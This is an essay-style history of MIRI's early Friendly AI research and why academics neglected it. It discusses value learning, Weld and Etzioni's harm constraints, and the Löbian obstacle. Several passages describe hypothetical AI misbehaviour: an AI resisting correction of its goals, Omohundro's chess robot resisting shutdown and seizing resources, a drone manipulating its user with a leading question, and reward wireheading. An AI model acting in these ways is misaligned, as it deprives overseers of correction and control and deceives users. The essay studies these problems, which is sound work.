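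The rest of the Institute's output gave such a reader much less. Muehlhauser wrote in early 2014 that when he spoke to the top researchers MIRI hoped to work with, perhaps the most common complaint was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to spend. MIRI had by then begun to publish more mathematical papers, so these researchers had probably seen more formal work than it could have shown them in 2010. The complaint also combines two problems that need different remedies, since clearer writing would not by itself give researchers anything to build on.

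### One idea in words and in symbols

One of the Institute's ideas was to build an AI that is unsure what its goals should be. The Institute published this idea both informally and formally, ten years apart.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky began with an AI that is certain of its goals. It has three, and its programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that if it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its three current goals, so it resists. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should instead treat its stated goals as guesses about something outside itself, which its programmers know more about. It would then welcome a correction as information. He called this "external reference semantics" and illustrated it with a series of dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The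 first version of the AI refuses to be corrected, but the last stops to check with him, because a ten-second delay would do little harm and could prevent a great deal if it has misunderstood the order.

The passage also works through an example in which an AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to a plan being Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 cases. In 72,000 of them the plan is Friendly and the programmers say so, and in 100 it is unFriendly but they call it Friendly by mistake. If the programmers call the plan Friendly, the AI's confidence therefore rises to 99.86 per cent (72,000 out of 72,100). If they call it unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90 per cent sure that the plan is bad. If they say nothing, its confidence that the plan is Friendly rises slightly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad plan than a good one.

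This is correct Bayesian reasoning about what the AI should believe, but Yudkowsky gave no rule for turning the belief into a decision to act, wait or ask. He admitted in a footnote that the AI trusts its programmers' statements because its programmers told it to, a circularity he considered real but not fatal. He also warned that a carelessly built system's goals would turn into proxies for whatever signals can change them. He did not work out how to tell a careless design from a sound one, so a researcher who liked the proposal could repeat it but could not show that any particular program satisfied it.

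Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, put a similar idea into a formula. His paper was one of 54 that the organisers of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence selected from 103 submissions. Dewey started from Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which acts so as to collect as much reward as possible. He argued that a powerful enough agent of this kind would take control of the source of its rewards. As an alternative he defined a "value learner", which chooses its next action by this rule, in slightly simplified notation:

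best action = argmaxₐ Σₕ P₁(h | p, a) × [ Σᵤ P₂(u | h) × u(h) ]

Here *p* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and *a* is an action it could take next. Each *h* is a complete history of the agent's observations and actions, from its start to some fixed end. P₁(h | p, a) is the probability of that history if the agent now does *a*. Each *u* is a utility function, which gives every history a score, u(h). P₂(u | h) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function, given everything that happens in *h*. The agent sums over all utility functions (Σᵤ) and all histories (Σₕ), then chooses the action with the highest total (argmaxₐ).

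A *LessWrong* post on the rule, *Value learners & wireheading*, describes a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one favouring each place. Suppose delivery to the right place scores 1, delivery to the wrong place scores 0, and phoning you first lowers the score by 0.1 because the sandwich gets cold. If the drone flies straight to your home, the rule gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and flying straight to your workplace also scores 0.5. If it phones, there are two equally likely histories, and in each your answer settles which utility function is right, so the drone goes to the right place and scores 0.9. The total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the drone phones. It checks with you for much the same reason as the AI in Yudkowsky's last dialogue, but here anyone can verify that the behaviour follows from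 the rule.

A reader can also look for cases where the rule goes wrong. Suppose your office is so far away that even a correct delivery there scores only 0.5 after the call. An honest question is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose the drone could also ask a leading question, to which you would say "home" wherever you were. If P₂ is set by your answer alone, home always becomes the right goal, so the leading question is worth 0.9 and the drone manipulates you. If P₂ is adjusted for how the drone asked, your answer carries no information, so the two utility functions keep their equal weights and the leading question is worth only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The problem is therefore the choice of P₂, and the next question is which choices are safe.

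*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) took up this problem and cited Dewey. Armstrong worked out the conditions under which some kinds of agent have a motive to interfere with the values they are learning, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally addressed the matter before. Yudkowsky's 2001 warning about proxies had come close to the same worry, but it was informal. Armstrong could extend Dewey's paper because it gave him an agent to analyse. He had attended the Institute's 2010 decision-theory workshop, however, so his paper shows that other people could use the formula, but not that mainstream AI researchers wanted it.

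The formula also made disagreements shorter. While Dewey's paper was still a draft, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard tried to prove that another of its designs, an agent with a fixed utility function, was really just a reward maximizer, by defining the reward so that the two equations matched. Dewey answered that rewards in Hutter's model come from the environment, so Hibbard couldn't define them that way. Other readers noticed that Dewey had left both probability functions unspecified, and suspected that specifying them was the hard part of the problem. They had a point, since P₂ has to contain everything a machine would need to know about inferring human values from evidence. No real computer could run the rule either, because it sums over every possible future.

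Dewey's reference list is also a small piece of evidence. Dewey was an associate of the Institute, and *Creating Friendly AI* had covered his subject at length, but the only work by Yudkowsky he cited was a conventionally published one, the 2008 chapter for Oxford University Press.

### Karnofsky's critique

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, May 2012) explains why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-director, had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and a very large share of the Institute's other public arguments. He made three main objections, but said he could not offer a tight refutation because the Institute's arguments were "too vague" to allow one. Each objection had many possible answers, and he could not tell which the Institute would defend.

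Karnofsky's best example was the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to you. He asked why a superhuman AI could not work the same way. A program that has calculated which action would most increase some quantity can either print the answer with its reasons or carry the action out. He thought the first kind much safer, and complained that the Institute assumed an advanced AI would be the second. The closest thing to a reply he could find was an old essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky did not think this addressed software like Google Maps.

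A definition would have made the dispute easier to settle. Dewey's rule, for instance, separates finding the best action from performing it, so Karnofsky could have asked what would go wrong if the machine stopped after finding it. The Institute's supporters could then have pointed to where they expected trouble.

More formal work of the kind the Institute had in mind might not have persuaded Karnofsky, however. Even if the Institute produced an apparently airtight argument that its AI was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked it, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where security proofs still fail after decades of practice, either because the proof contains an error or because its definition of "secure" leaves something out. Karnofsky trusted experiment and feedback far more than theory.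 He still wanted the Institute to produce achievements that outsiders could recognise, and he thought it published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on *LessWrong* posts and rationality training than on theory.

Karnofsky was a charity analyst with no background in AI research, so his difficulty in pinning down the arguments doesn't directly show how a computer scientist would have read them. But friends of the Institute shared some of his dissatisfaction. In his conversation with Karnofsky the year before, Tallinn had wished for more insights and tools to make AI development safer. He suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave.

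Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, replied that its complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained. He added in the comments that before September 2011 the Institute had no list of the research problems it was working on. He said it had also not explained timeless decision theory, which he called its major public technical breakthrough, in a form that most specialists could follow. He had now hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write such an explanation for a leading journal. A clearer explanation could have solved only part of the problem, because people who worked on this family of theories online acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had yet found an exact version that gave the answers they wanted.

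### What machine-learning researchers wanted

Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, cared about AI safety and knew MIRI's work well. *Conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014) paraphrases a discussion the two men had that January. Steinhardt thought that much of Yudkowsky's writing was neither clear nor concise, and that it was better at winning converts to a view. He thought sceptical and capable people do not necessarily want to read something designed to be exciting. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky had a different idea of clarity. Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel a conclusion in their bones, while Muehlhauser tried to give them a well-organised map of the argument.

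Steinhardt had a more basic objection. He doubted that decision theory mattered to safety, so when Muehlhauser wanted advice on persuading AI researchers that it did, Steinhardt said he could not help. A clearer or more rigorous account of Newcomb's Problem would not have changed his mind. Muehlhauser half agreed, and thought that research on generating programs automatically from a description of what they should do might well prove more useful.

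Steinhardt named a formal problem that researchers would have liked someone to solve. Specialists in program analysis are fairly good at proving that a program meets a stated requirement, but much worse at finding a requirement that captures what people actually want. Few of them work on this because they know it is hard and see no promising approach. He advised MIRI to show researchers a clearly identified next difficulty and look for a way to measure progress on it, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate. Friendly AI could be described as a larger version of the same problem, but the Institute had not reduced it to something a specialist could tackle in a year.

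A few months earlier, Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky had debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Yudkowsky described an AI that had made people happy in thousands of trials because that was the only way it could get them to smile. Once it became powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it would stop making people happy. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its goal strangely brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference all along and that its programmers had misread its goal. He offered to show how any better design Steinhardt specified would fail. They moved on without one, and neither side could show that the other was wrong.

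They also disagreed about what kind of rigour to aim for. Everyone present expected the behaviour of a general AI to be very hard to predict. Yudkowsky concluded that its builders would need something close to mathematical proof for the parts that modify the system. Steinhardt thought the complexity was a reason to rely less on proof and more on the statistical guarantees familiar in machine learning. So the Institute could have published many theorems in logic before 2013 and still have offered little to the largest group of mainstream AI researchers.

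Steinhardt then mentioned existing research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver values, for example that smooth road is better than bumpy road and that leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this as a type of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. He quickly saw its limits, since people had sorted the types of road in advance and the program could not form the concept of slipperiness for itself. Steinhardt agreed that it came nowhere near solving the general problem. But the mainstream literature contained a working method for learning goals from evidence, and the Institute's main researcher on that subject did not know of it.

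### Goertzel and Wang

Researchers on general AI shared the Institute's interest in machines as capable as people, and some of them knew its work closely. Ben Goertzel had noticed the lack of rigour long before he became the Institute's director of research. *Re: supergoal stability* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a reply to Goertzel in a mailing-list debate about whether a self-improving AI would keep its goals, quotes him as writing, "All we are giving are heuristic arguments." He included his own arguments in this, and recalled that people had also argued informally about the stability of the weather until the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He thought intuitions about complex systems were very likely to be wrong.

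Ten years later Goertzel objected to the mathematics that the Institute did rely on. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated whether logic, probability theory and decision theory describe how any good mind should reason. The usual proofs that probability theory is the right way to handle uncertainty rest on a few assumptions, one of which is roughly that a mind must reach the same estimate of a claim by whatever route it reasons. Goertzel argued that only a mind with unlimited computing power could do this, so the proofs do not apply to real minds. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate more or less well, and said he would build an AI out of computable approximations to it.

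Goertzel used probability heavily in his own designs. But he would have had doubts about any theorem that the Institute derived for ideal reasoners, including Dewey's formula, because he wanted evidence about systems that someone could build.

Pei Wang, another designer of general AI systems, also published a dialogue with Muehlhauser in 2012. He thought poorly of the Institute's arguments and did not believe that an AI would improve itself so quickly that people lost control of it. Muehlhauser was dismayed and decided that the Institute needed to communicate better. In the discussion that followed, someone quoted an academic's remark that Friendly AI had serious conceptual problems and that researchers on general AI had ignored it only because nobody had bothered to criticise it. Another participant thought the lack of criticism was natural, because Yudkowsky had never made his claims about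 AI concrete enough to criticise. Someone else suggested that the arguments might simply be bad and that better communication would not help.

Goertzel and Wang engaged with the Institute's claims and rejected some of the premises. Their disagreement weakens the idea that specialists would have accepted those claims if a formal version had existed.

### Whether the philosophy had to come first

Muehlhauser described research on Friendly AI as moving from philosophy to mathematics and then to engineering. On this view, the Institute's early essays were a necessary first stage, because someone has to describe a problem in words before anyone can define it exactly. The history of value learning partly supports him, since Yudkowsky had set out the main idea a decade before Dewey's formula. Yudkowsky's unpublished work of 2003 to 2009 also contained early versions of many of the problems that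 MIRI later stated more precisely.

But the first stage lasted a long time, and other people were already doing the second. The earlier research that Muehlhauser listed in MIRI's review includes a 2003 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will serve its goal. Schmidhuber took the goal as given, so he did not answer Yudkowsky's question about which goal to choose, but he showed that formal work on self-improving AI was possible when the Institute was three years old.

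Academics also cite plenty of work that contains no theorems. AI researchers have cited Alan Turing's 1950 paper ever since it was published, although it contains no proofs. It did give them a definite test to argue about, which is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Chalmers's article on the Singularity is also an informal argument, and many academics responded to it. As a *LessWrong* summary of the article notes, Chalmers cited *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* when he discussed programming friendly values into a machine. A lack of formal results therefore cannot explain why most philosophers ignored the Institute.

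This explanation works better for AI researchers, but it is incomplete. The technical core of a conference paper builds on other people's definitions and methods, and the Institute had almost none to offer before 2009. But authors also cite informal writing in their introductions to explain why their problem matters, and AI researchers could have cited the Institute's essays there if they had been working on a related problem. Dewey's experience at the conference in August 2011 suggests that few of them were. He reported that most people there had understood his basic argument against reward-seeking machines, but almost nobody seemed convinced that the issue was urgent or that anyone could solve it.

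## The explanation that the field had no use for the question yet, tested on similar work

The doubts Dewey met in 2011 make sense if AI was too weak at the time. The best programs had trouble identifying the objects in a photograph, and none would have resisted being switched off. On this explanation, mainstream AI researchers ignored the Institute because its question did not come up in their daily work, and a better paper in a better journal would have changed little until AI improved.

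In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt said that academics often agree a problem is really important but don't feel they have the tools to solve it. They then wait, work on a related problem or try to develop the tools.

Muehlhauser had met a cruder version of the same attitude in researchers who told him that AI was 300 years away. When he asked what they had read on the subject, they said they just thought it was a long way off. He noticed that they saw no reason to spend time on the work he wanted them to care about because it would not affect their lives in the next five years.

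Steinhardt thought the timing of AI mattered less than Muehlhauser supposed. He could see the next basic problems and work on those whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser objected that someone who expects AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on biosecurity instead. Steinhardt agreed that such an estimate might affect which subfield a person enters, but not which problems they choose within it.

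If Steinhardt was right, a distant date alone was not enough to keep researchers away, because whether they could start also depended on having a next step to take. He believed they had one by 2014, since the tools existed to begin the very hard job of writing down exactly what a program should do. His remark therefore supports a weaker version of the explanation, that the field could have begun earlier but had little reason to hurry.

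### When interest grew

Counts of published papers fit this explanation. Juric and colleagues found a marked rise in AI safety research from 2015. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh saw growth in their sample from 2016, which they assume was partly caused by the spread of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data. Selman had given a similar reason for his colleagues' change of mind about risk.

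According to Juric and colleagues, most of the growth was in subjects with near-term applications, such as explaining a program's decisions or protecting it from inputs designed to make it err. Two topics close to the Institute's concerns, how to interrupt an AI safely and how to stop it from gaming its rewards, got much less attention. Researchers turned first to the problems of systems they already had, as this explanation predicts.

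Neither survey can show what caused the rise. Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out in 2014 and could have had the same effect as deep learning at about the same time. Juric and colleagues also warn that the number of journals and conferences was growing, which makes almost any subject seem to grow. Several people with advantages that the Institute lacked wrote about similar questions before 2014, and the reception of their work is more helpful for distinguishing between the five explanations.

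### A call to arms in 1994

Weld and Etzioni had almost every advantage with *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They were computer scientists at the University of Washington, they presented the paper at AAAI, and part of their funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. The title comes from Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

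In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. They wanted to rule out such plans without making the agent compare every possible plan, so they defined two kinds of constraint.

The stricter one is called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies it if the following holds after every action *j*:

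if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ is a description of the world at the start, and Wⱼ is a description of it after action *j*. C is a condition such as "this file is on tape or still exists", and Cθ is that condition applied to one particular file. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. So anything that met the condition at the start must keep meeting it. The agent does not have to repair existing violations. If it has orders to keep Al Gore's files private, it can ignore one that was already public. These constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

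The other constraint, *restore*, lets the agent break a condition temporarily as long as it makes the condition true again by the end. An agent might decompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again. A direct order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

The agent's planning program checks each new action against the constraints before adding it. If an action would delete paper.tex, which has no copy on tape, the program can make the deletion safe by copying the file to tape first, or it can reject the action and look for another way to free space. Each check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects the action has multiplied by the length of the constraint.

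Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. Their agent knew everything relevant about its world, nothing else could change it, and every action had a predictable result. They were wary of the second half of Asimov's law because an agent with a duty to prevent harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They said the "positronic brain" of Asimov's stories was still out of reach and wrote nothing about machines smarter than their makers.

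Other researchers could still build on the paper. The conference paper *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) dealt with agents whose actions have uncertain results. It introduced four types of safety constraint, adapted a standard planning method to obey them, proved that the new method was correct and reported results from a real deployment. Weld and Etzioni's paper reappeared in 2009 in a volume on safety and security in multiagent systems.

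That is a respectable amount of later attention for a conference paper, but Pynadath and Tambe did not present their response until 2001, and safety did not become a major subject in the 1990s even though two insiders had offered a precise method. A likely reason is that the field had no use for the question yet, since few people were using software agents that could do much damage.

### Hibbard's papers

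Bill Hibbard, who challenged Dewey's formula, was also a university scientist, though in another field. He worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Bill Hibbard*, was the principal author of a leading program for displaying weather simulations in three dimensions.

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) is a three-page column in a computer graphics magazine, published the same year as Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard thought laws like Asimov's would fail because laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the idea of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. He saw that a machine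 with a single target, such as average happiness, might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. The column contains no mathematics, and its last section is a message to future superintelligent machines.

Hibbard soon changed the design. Yudkowsky had criticised the column in his draft chapter on AI, and in a 2006 exchange Hibbard replied that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition of emotions. He quoted a 2004 paper of his own, in which he had proposed that machines should keep learning to recognise people and their happiness because the world would keep changing. He had presented this early form of value learning at an AAAI symposium, a smaller and more specialised meeting than the association's main conference.

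A year later, the organisers of another AAAI symposium, this one on machine ethics, rejected *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) but offered Hibbard a poster. The paper called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, because such machines threatened to end the rough equality of intelligence among people. One reviewer complained of oversimplified background sections and too many false or questionable statements. Hibbard replied that the reviewer had given no example of an error in those sections.

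The association's symposia accepted Hibbard's idea under the title *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* and rejected him when he put superintelligence and politics in the title. Stigma could explain the two decisions, but different people organised the meetings, and the papers differed in more than their titles. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* gives another possible reason for his poor fit. All but one of the accepted papers on how to build ethical machines used formal logic, while Hibbard thought that learning from rewards was the essence of intelligence.

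Hibbard later wrote in the form that AI researchers expect. In 2012 he published an article in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* about "wireheading", in which a machine deludes itself to score well. He showed that an agent would have no reason to delude itself if it scored its own model of the world instead of its raw observations. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, another of his papers, won the Institute's prize that December for the best safety paper at the year's conference on general AI, and he became a research associate of the Institute the same month.

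The prize did not bring lasting attention. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the paper had been largely forgotten. He is not neutral about how his own work was received, but he had little to gain by exaggerating its neglect in an essay meant to show the paper's worth.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a physicist by training, ran his own small company, Self-Aware Systems, in Palo Alto. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

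He gave a ten-minute version at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript. He asked his audience to imagine a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. More energy and computing power would help it play, so it has a reason to take them from others. It also has a reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help it for ever. But it will guard its goal carefully, because a change to that goal would, judged by the goal it has now, spoil its whole future.

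The argument relies on a standard theorem in economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel and never becoming better off by your own standards. According to the theorem, an agent can avoid being exploited in ways like this only if it acts as though it were maximising the average value of some numerical score. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find such flaws in themselves and remove them, whatever their original design.

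He also discussed exceptions. In one, which he credited to Shulman, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals so that they would be afraid to attack it.

Omohundro proved no new theorem, and his conclusions depend on machines being powerful enough to act on such reasoning. Mark Waser, another writer on general AI, argued in 2008 that the danger was smaller because intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. But Omohundro made a definite claim in a short paper, using terms that economists and many AI researchers already knew. Russell and Norvig discussed his chess example in their textbook two years later, even though he had presented it at a specialist conference whose proceedings Goertzel co-edited.

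### Bostrom before his book

Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and a post at Oxford, and he published in peer-reviewed journals. In a 2003 conference paper he described a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into factories for them.

In his 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, written for philosophers in their usual style, Bostrom developed the point into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal, and its intelligence would not lead it to adopt a nobler one. The second, which he called instrumental convergence, is that Omohundro's drives would appear in machines with very different goals.

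Before 2014, the people who used these papers were mostly philosophers, people at the Institute and others already interested in the risks of advanced AI. There is little sign that machine-learning researchers did. A paper at a 2016 AAAI workshop gave a mathematical model of the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom had described.

### What the comparison supports

The table compares these works. Its last column lists known uses by other people instead of citation totals, because a magazine column, a philosophy article and an AI conference paper attract citations at very different rates.

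| Work | Author's standing | Venue | Formal content | Tie to the Singularity | Known use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Established AI researchers | Leading AI conference | Definitions and an algorithm | None, despite the title from science fiction | Pynadath and Tambe's extension, 2001; reprint, 2009 |
| Hibbard, 2001 | University scientist in another field | Computer graphics magazine | None | Strong | Yudkowsky's criticism, 2006 |
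| Hibbard, 2012 (prize paper) | The same | Specialist conference on general AI | Definition of an agent | Strong, with a prize from the Institute | Largely forgotten by 2019, by his own account |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Physicist with his own company | Specialist conference on general AI | Appeal to a known theorem | Self-improving machines | Russell and Norvig, 2010; Bostrom, 2012; AAAI workshop, 2016 |
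| Bostrom, 2012 | Oxford philosopher | Peer-reviewed philosophy journal | None | Superintelligent machines | Philosophers and allies; AAAI workshop, 2016 |

All five explanations predict that AI researchers would find some use for Weld and Etzioni's paper, so its modest success doesn't favor any one of them. The paper does narrow the stigma explanation. AAAI accepted it even though it was named after a law from science fiction, which suggests that the association with fiction alone did not put reviewers off. Reviewers may have been more tolerant because Weld and Etzioni were colleagues writing about disk space.

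Bostrom's record is the hardest to explain if the Institute's publishing habits were the reason its work was neglected. He had academic credentials, published in a journal and used academic vocabulary, yet his work on advanced AI had little influence on machine learning before 2014. The subject's stigma, the lack of formal results or the lack of any present use could each explain this. Muehlhauser's remedy would probably have brought the Institute the same kind of readers as Bostrom had, who were mainly philosophers. Philosophers can discuss a machine before it exists, so the weakness of AI in 2004 cannot explain why they passed over *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Its language and place of publication explain that better.

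Hibbard's prize paper counts against the idea that only formal work was missing. He defined an agent mathematically, much as Dewey had, but few people seem to have taken it further. Someone who favours the formal explanation could reasonably reply that his agent was too idealised to help anyone write a program, but they would largely be conceding that researchers wanted something they could use on the systems they had.

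Omohundro's paper fits none of the explanations neatly. It was published at the edge of the field, proved nothing new and described machines that did not exist, yet the standard textbook cited it within two years. Its clear, self-contained argument must have helped. But a textbook discussion of risk also needs vivid examples, and a paper can provide one long before researchers can use it in an experiment. The textbook cited Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter in the same pages, so the Institute could also get this kind of citation when it published something suitable.

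These cases suggest that AI researchers neglected work on superhuman machines, whoever wrote it, mainly because it came too early. But this explanation is hard to prove wrong, because it predicts neglect for nearly everything written before 2014. Research that could have been useful to the Institute's subject already existed, including the programs that inferred a driver's goals, and Steinhardt thought other tools were ready too. Timing also does little to explain why one early paper did better than another.

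The sample is small, and these authors are in it partly because people still remember them. A search for forgotten papers on dangerous AI might turn up several more like Hibbard's, or a well-cited one that breaks the pattern. The authors also had ties to the Institute. Omohundro was one of its advisers by 2014, Hibbard joined it as an associate, and Bostrom had edited Yudkowsky's chapters, so any prejudice against the Institute could have extended to them.

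Weld and Etzioni had no such connection, but they also differ from the others in almost every other way, so it is impossible to tell which of their advantages mattered. A better test would be a case where an established AI researcher published formal work on superhuman machines in a leading venue before 2014. Schmidhuber's 2003 work on a self-rewriting machine is the closest case, but he did not ask whether the machine's goal was safe.

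## What happened after the Institute turned to workshops and formal papers

In early 2013, just after it became MIRI, the organisation began to do much of what its critics had asked for. It cut back its outreach, held workshops with mathematicians and wrote up formal problems. Some of the resulting papers passed peer review. If the form of the early work had been the main obstacle to citation, AI researchers should then have started citing MIRI.

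### The case for mathematics

*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* announced that MIRI would now do only research, mainly on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). The announcement followed dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. Rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI left most outreach to the Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge, because both had the prestige of an elite university.

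MIRI thought a few problems in Friendly AI were already clear enough for outside mathematicians to work on, but others were not. For example, nobody could yet state precisely what it means to extrapolate a person's values.

It argued above all that mathematics gains academic "traction" more easily than strategy research, such as forecasts of how advanced AI might arrive. Strategy research crosses several fields, involves speculation and depends on assumptions that many academics don't share. A mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a well-stated problem and enjoy working on it without thinking that it matters to society.

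MIRI already had an encouraging example of formal work attracting mathematicians' attention. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. At a workshop in November 2012, four researchers found a partial way around this, a system that assigns probabilities to its sentences and can describe those probabilities with arbitrarily small error, though not exactly. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result on its blog, apparently this one, Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented within hours. Gowers had started the Polymath Project and won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

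Gowers's comment showed that a prominent outsider would read MIRI's mathematics, but it was weak evidence that citations would follow. He liked doing mathematics on blogs, and he was responding to a result in logic, a subject few machine-learning researchers keep up with.

### The workshops of 2013

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The first lasted three weeks in April and had 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout. The others lasted a week each, and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted one of them at Oxford. In MIRI's review of the year, Muehlhauser counted 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three of the 35 held faculty posts, and almost all were under 30 and had published little.

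The December workshop led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, although it ended the year with one full-time researcher and four other staff. But the Institute published most of this work without peer review, as it always had.

He was disappointed that the participants did not go on to do more work of their own. He thought more experienced researchers would know the related results and how to write for peer review, but he was not attracting many of them. In a companion review of MIRI's work on strategy, he wrote that graduate students often asked for projects but that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door".

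Muehlhauser had also looked for earlier work on each of the open problems that Yudkowsky had described, and he found some every time. Game theorists had studied agents that cooperate with others like themselves since the 1960s. Computer scientists, including Pynadath and Tambe, had studied machines that hand decisions back to people. He concluded that Friendly AI need not be an "alien" programme outside the universities, since researchers could often state its problems without mentioning Friendly AI at all. But he worried that people who treated such a problem purely as mathematics could end up working on a version of it that was no use for safety. As MIRI made it easier for academics to join in, it had less control over whether they studied what it needed.

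By the following summer, MIRI was again focusing on people it already knew. Muehlhauser reported in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops, and he planned to invite mostly "veterans". He also planned to publish Yudkowsky's blog essays as a book, because the people who had contributed most had read them.

MIRI recruited staff through the workshops. Nate Soares, a software engineer, studied the textbooks on MIRI's recommended list on his own and attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI hired him the next year, and he became its executive director in June 2015.

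### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

One of the problems discussed at these workshops was the Löbian obstacle. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein, a researcher who had attended two of the workshops, traced MIRI's interest in the problem to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems design better AI systems, each one needs some reason to trust the next.

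In a hypothetical example, a machine runs a greenhouse and may act only if it can first prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the plants will survive. Its makers then propose replacing it with a faster machine that has the same rule and axioms. The old machine cannot check every future action of the new one, because the new machine will meet situations and find proofs that the old one cannot foresee. It can conclude only that whenever the new machine acts, there will be a proof that the plants will survive. To approve the replacement, it must infer from the existence of such a proof that the plants will in fact survive.

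Let P be a claim such as "if the new machine opens the vent, the plants will survive", and write □P for "the axioms prove P". The old machine needs to prove

□P → P

without having proved P itself. People take this step without thinking whenever they trust a theorem they have not checked. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P.

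His proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P". Logicians can build such self-referring sentences out of arithmetic. Suppose the axioms prove □P → P. If L has a proof, the axioms prove "if L has a proof, then P", and they also prove that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then P. But that statement is just L, so the argument has proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

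If the axioms could prove □P → P for every claim P, they would prove every claim, including 0 = 1. The greenhouse machine can approve only actions of its successor that it could have proved safe itself, which largely defeats the purpose of a cleverer successor. It could instead choose a successor with weaker axioms, because strong axioms can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But that successor would then need a successor with even weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the last.

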